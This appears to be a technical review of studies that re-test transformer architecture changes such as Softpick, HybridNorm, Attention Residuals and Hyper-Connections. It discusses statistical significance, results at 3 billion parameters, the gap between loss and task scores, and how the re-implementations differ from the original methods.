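Zhao and colleagues trained every model on about 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer, learning rate and data order. (The batch size and number of steps they list multiply out to 46 billion tokens, or two passes over their data.) They did no tuning for individual changes. FLOPs and parameter counts stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's, except that the two models with Selective Attention had 2.07% fewer parameters.

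Their main measure was an average score on 12 tests of common sense, science knowledge, reading and similar skills. Three baseline runs with different seeds averaged 48.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They trained most of the modified models once and expressed each gain or loss as a multiple of that standard deviation. They then retrained some of the models at 3 billion parameters, where the baseline scored 49.89%. The table gives gaps from the baseline in points:

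| Change | What it does | Gap at 1.2 billion | In standard deviations | Gap at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to exactly zero | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after the feed-forward layer instead of before | +0.67 | +3.2 | failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each layer | +0.51 | +2.5 | +0.99 |
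| ReLU² | Squares the activation in an ungated feed-forward layer | +0.49 | +2.4 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lets some heads mask tokens for the others | +0.45 | +2.2 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different gate to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.1 | +1.18 |
| DenseFormer | Averages all earlier layers with fixed learned weights | −0.20 | −1.0 | not run |
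| LayerScale | Scales each layer's output, starting near zero | −0.91 | −4.4 | not run |
| Hyper-Connections | Adds a parallel stream between layers | −2.03 | −9.8 | failed to train |
| Attention Residuals | Lets each layer choose among earlier layers | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores with the sequence length | −6.21 | −29.9 | failed to train |
| Sigmoid Attention | Replaces softmax with a sigmoid | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

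Of the 19 changes, six scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below, and seven fell in between. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, two of the gains (Softpick and HybridNorm) and five of the losses remained significant.

### How strong the two surviving gains are

The correction is less strict than it looks, because the test treats the baseline's standard deviation as known exactly, although Zhao and colleagues estimated it from three runs. A t-test that accounts for error in both the baseline's standard deviation and its average gives a p-value of 0.11 for HybridNorm's single run, which is not significant even before correcting for 19 tests.

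Softpick has better support because Zhao and colleagues trained it with three seeds. The scores were 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, all above the best baseline run (48.53%). Their t-test on these runs gives p = 0.0053, which is still above the 0.0026 threshold after correcting for 19 tests. They argue that the correction is unnecessary because this test concerns a single method, but it still applies because they picked Softpick for extra runs as the strongest of its kind. Softpick probably does help by a little under one point in this setting. The main evidence is that all three runs agree and the gain reappeared at 3 billion parameters.

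The study could also easily miss real gains. After the correction, a change had to score about 0.63 points above the baseline to count as significant. By the reasoning behind the sample-size rule, a change with a true gain of half a point would reach that threshold in only about 30% of single runs. Half a point is a typical gain in this table, so a change that failed the test may still help.

Zhao and colleagues also give two conflicting descriptions of the seeds. In one, each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, while in the other, the data order stayed fixed. This probably matters little, since Kim and colleagues found that varying either one produces most of the spread.

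### The order changes at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues attempted 13 of the 20 configurations at 3 billion parameters, again without changing the recipe. Three diverged, meaning their values blew up until training broke down. HybridNorm, one of the two modifications whose gains had survived, diverged with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500, shortly after the learning rate peaked, so one unlucky seed was not the cause. A plausible explanation is that this kind of normalisation is known to become unstable in deeper networks. Zhao and colleagues didn't try a lower learning rate, so we don't know whether HybridNorm would train at this size with better settings.

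All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the baseline at the larger size, but in a different order. QK-Norm with GeGLU, which was indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size, came first. Softpick fell from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sizes for these seven changes, calculated from the published scores, is −0.43 (Zhao and colleagues give −0.27). With seven models, neither value is reliably different from zero.

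The average gain of the seven changes rose from 0.50 points to 1.17. Either these changes help larger models more, or the 3-billion-parameter baseline, which was trained only once, scored low because of its random seed. A low baseline would inflate all seven gains. But to erase even the smallest gain, its score would have to be too low by 0.93 points, which is more than four times the standard deviation at the smaller size.

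This result fits poorly with the main finding that most modifications do not transfer. Several changes that failed the corrected test at 1.2 billion parameters gained a point or more at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues included only candidates that had already scored above the baseline, so the seven don't represent all 19. Still, the larger runs suggest that the smaller ones were too noisy to identify all the useful changes.

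### When loss does not predict task scores

Zhao and colleagues also recorded the loss on held-out text, and found two changes whose scores fell much further than the loss would suggest:

| Model at 1.2 billion parameters | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.82% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.22% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.29% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.17% |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.08% |
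| Attention Residuals | 2.817 | 42.18% |

Sigmoid Attention has a loss 2.3% higher than the baseline's but scores 16 points lower. SSMax has a loss 3.0% higher than the baseline's and scores 6 points lower. SSMax and Attention Residuals have almost the same score, although their losses differ by 0.25.

Zhao and colleagues overstate the case when they argue that a ranking by loss would put Sigmoid Attention and SSMax near the baseline. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a 2.3% higher loss is about what a quarter fewer parameters would cause. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, its loss changed by only 0.015, compared with a gap of 0.058 for Sigmoid Attention. Anyone comparing losses carefully would have rejected both changes. However, the losses understated the damage, and ranking by loss put Sigmoid Attention above SSMax even though its scores were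 10 points lower.

They explain Sigmoid Attention's lower scores by pointing out that softmax makes a token's attention weights add up to one, which lets the model concentrate on a single earlier word. LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, often requires finding one such word, and Sigmoid Attention's score on it fell from 42% to nearly zero. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. They say that scores on the other 11 tests fell by 3 to 8 points each, which would make the average drop at most 11 points, not 16. The figures for SSMax also seem inconsistent, since drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every test can't easily average 6.

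Narang and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Across their variants, the rank correlation between loss and task quality was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for question answering. These correlations include variants with very poor losses, so they overstate the agreement among good models. Transparent attention, which gives later parts of the network a weighted mix of encoder layers, had a loss only 2% above the baseline's but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE. The Evolved Transformer had a slightly higher loss than the baseline and scored higher on SuperGLUE, but it scored 10.76 on summarisation, compared with the baseline's 17.78.

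Task scores are closer to what users want, but they are also noisy. In the hardware check, the baseline's average score changed by only 0.01 points, but its score on one yes-or-no reading test changed by 2.9 points. Using both the loss and the average task score is safer, because a design is unlikely to improve both by chance.

### Attention Residuals as a disputed case

In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the next layer reads the total. *Attention Residuals* replaces the total with a weighted average. Each layer *l* has a learned query vector *w*, and it gives the output *v* of each earlier layer *i* a weight:

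αᵢ = softmax(*w* · norm(*v*ᵢ))

The layer's input is then the sum of αᵢ*v*ᵢ, so a layer can use an early layer's output directly. This adds one vector and one small normalisation per layer. A "block" version uses fewer resources: it splits the layers into about eight groups, sums the outputs within each group, and averages over the groups.

*Attention Residuals* (2026), by the Kimi team at Moonshot AI, proposed a method of the same name and compared it with ordinary residuals in mixture-of-experts models of five sizes, from 194 to 528 million active parameters. Every model used settings chosen for the baseline, which should favour the baseline. The full version lowered the loss by 0.021 to 0.032 at every size. Based on the fitted curves, the baseline would need 1.25 times the compute to match the block version. In a separate test at fixed compute, Attention Residuals had the lower loss in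 all 25 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads. In a model with 48 billion total parameters, the block version matched or beat the baseline on all 15 benchmarks.

Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result, a loss 0.33 higher and a score 6 points lower. They say that they checked their version line by line against the original, but the two differ:

| | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
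| Score for each earlier layer | *w* · norm(*v*) | *w* · norm(*v*), divided by about 45 |
| Query vectors at the start | zero | random, with standard deviation 0.02 |
| Where the averaging applies | before every attention and feed-forward layer | after attention |
| Model | mixture of experts, up to 528 million active parameters | dense, 1.2 billion parameters |
| Change in loss | −0.021 to −0.032 | +0.33 |

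The Kimi team stresses that the query vectors must start at zero, so that every earlier layer begins with equal weight. With the random start, the weights are still nearly equal, since dividing by 45 (the square root of the model's width, 2,048) leaves starting scores of only about 0.02 in size. The division matters more, because a query vector must grow 45 times as large to pick out one layer as sharply.

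These differences don't fully explain the failure. When the Kimi team altered parts of the method, for example by using fixed weights or dropping the normalisation, every version still had a lower loss than the baseline. A loss 13% above the baseline's suggests a problem in the adaptation or in how it interacted with the training recipe.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method may help only in much larger mixture-of-experts models. The original results don't support a size requirement, since the gain was already present at 194 million active parameters. They do leave open whether dense models benefit less, because the Kimi team's comparisons all used mixtures of experts.

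At least one other developer has since adopted the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model, describes using the block version. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also uses Attention Residuals. Adoption is much weaker evidence than a controlled test by an independent team.

The method also uses extra memory, which FLOPs don't measure. Training runs that use activation checkpointing normally discard most layer outputs, but the full version needs all of them later. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that a simple implementation of the full version therefore triples the number of saved values. The block version saves far fewer, and the Kimi team found that it added less than 4% to training time with purpose-built software.

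### Hyper-Connections as a disputed case

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead widened the residual stream, usually to four parallel copies. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the copies and adds its output to each copy with a learned weight. The copies also mix with one another. In the "dynamic" version, the weights depend on the token.

They trained models with and without the change on 500 billion tokens. In a dense model with about 1 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.811 to 2.781 and the average task score rose from 62.5% to 63.8%. In a dense 7-billion-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.581 to 2.559, with 0.02% more parameters and 0.15% more FLOPs. A mixture of experts with 7 billion total parameters gained 6 points on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. They trained each configuration once and left out several tests whose scores swung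 by more than 20% between neighbouring checkpoints. The loss results are more convincing than the task scores, because every version with at least two copies beat the baseline and a single-copy version did not.

Zhao and colleagues tested a much simpler model with two streams, an ordinary one and a slow-moving average of the layers' outputs, which the model adds back with a learned weight. It omits the learned mixing of copies, because their shared code had no place to put it. Zhu and colleagues had already found that this mixing provided most of the benefit. When they froze the weights that control it, the 1-billion-parameter model's loss rose from 2.781 to 2.802, which erased 0.021 of the 0.030 gain.

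The re-test gives scale as part of the reason for the failure, stating that the original gains came from a model with 671 billion parameters. But Zhu and colleagues trained nothing larger than 7 billion, and their smallest model was about the size of the re-test's models. The amount of training differed more, with the re-test's models trained on about a twentieth as much text. The shorter training could have made the method look either better or worse. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, two rival methods beat the baseline early in training and fell behind it later.

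The Kimi team has since tested a light version of mHC, a close relative of Hyper-Connections that constrains their mixing to keep training stable. It had a lower loss than ordinary residuals at all five sizes, by 0.019 to 0.026. The team had no reason to favor a method competing with their own, so this is good evidence that widening the residual stream can help. Raschka notes that DeepSeek V4, a model from another Chinese company, uses mHC.

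The Kimi team and Zhao and colleagues both found that DenseFormer performed about the same as the baseline. The Kimi team measured a loss of 1.767 for DenseFormer and 1.766 for the baseline, and in the re-test by Zhao and colleagues, DenseFormer scored within one standard deviation of the baseline. The re-test's method can therefore reproduce an independent result when it tests a faithful implementation.

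### Objections to a shared recipe

Both studies are open to the objection that a shared training recipe favours the design it was made for. Narang and colleagues reply that a useful improvement should work without much tuning. They add that if the settings were the problem, a few designs should have happened to do well with them, and few did. This second argument is weak, because settings that suit the baseline are more likely to hurt a new design than to help it. Narang and colleagues also departed from the shared recipe for two variants, which did much better with a different optimizer.

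Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method would bring back the problem of unequal effort. Equal search budgets would avoid that but require many more runs. Because these studies compare methods under the baseline's settings, gains over the baseline are stronger evidence than losses.

Incorrect code is another possible cause. Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the implementations were correct. Zhao and colleagues instead list how their versions differ from the originals. Readers can see from the list that their Hyper-Connections lacks most of the original mechanism, and that their Selective Attention applies its mask within each layer, while the original accumulates the mask across layers.

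The codebase could also be unusual. Narang and colleagues answer that one of the original Transformer's inventors wrote their implementation and that it had produced leading results. Zhao and colleagues answer that their baseline has the same main components as widely used open models. Both replies show that the baselines were sound, but a new component may still not fit into the code around it.

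### What "does not transfer" means

In these studies, a change does not transfer if it brings no reliable improvement when other people put it into their own model and train it with their own settings. Such failures are useful to know about for someone who wants a change that works immediately, because they mean that any given published gain is less likely to reappear in a new codebase. They are also a good reason to distrust a gain that only the inventors have measured.

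The verdict doesn't mean that the original result was wrong. The change may still matter, since the seven changes close to the baseline in the 2026 study could each have an effect of several tenths of a point. The verdict also covers quite different outcomes. DenseFormer tied with the baseline, HybridNorm helped at one size and failed to train at another, and the simplified Hyper-Connections lost by two points, though that result is weak evidence about the full method.

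Zhao and colleagues recommend several seeds, task scores alongside loss, and a check at a second size. Narang and colleagues recommend trying a change in several unrelated codebases. This would address the main weakness of both studies, because researchers using a single codebase can't tell a poor design from a poor fit with the surrounding code. For a change that seems to fail badly, the next step that takes the least compute is to reproduce the original experiment at its smallest published size. If the gain appears there, the implementation works, and the researchers can then change the model, data and recipe one at a time to find where the gain disappears.
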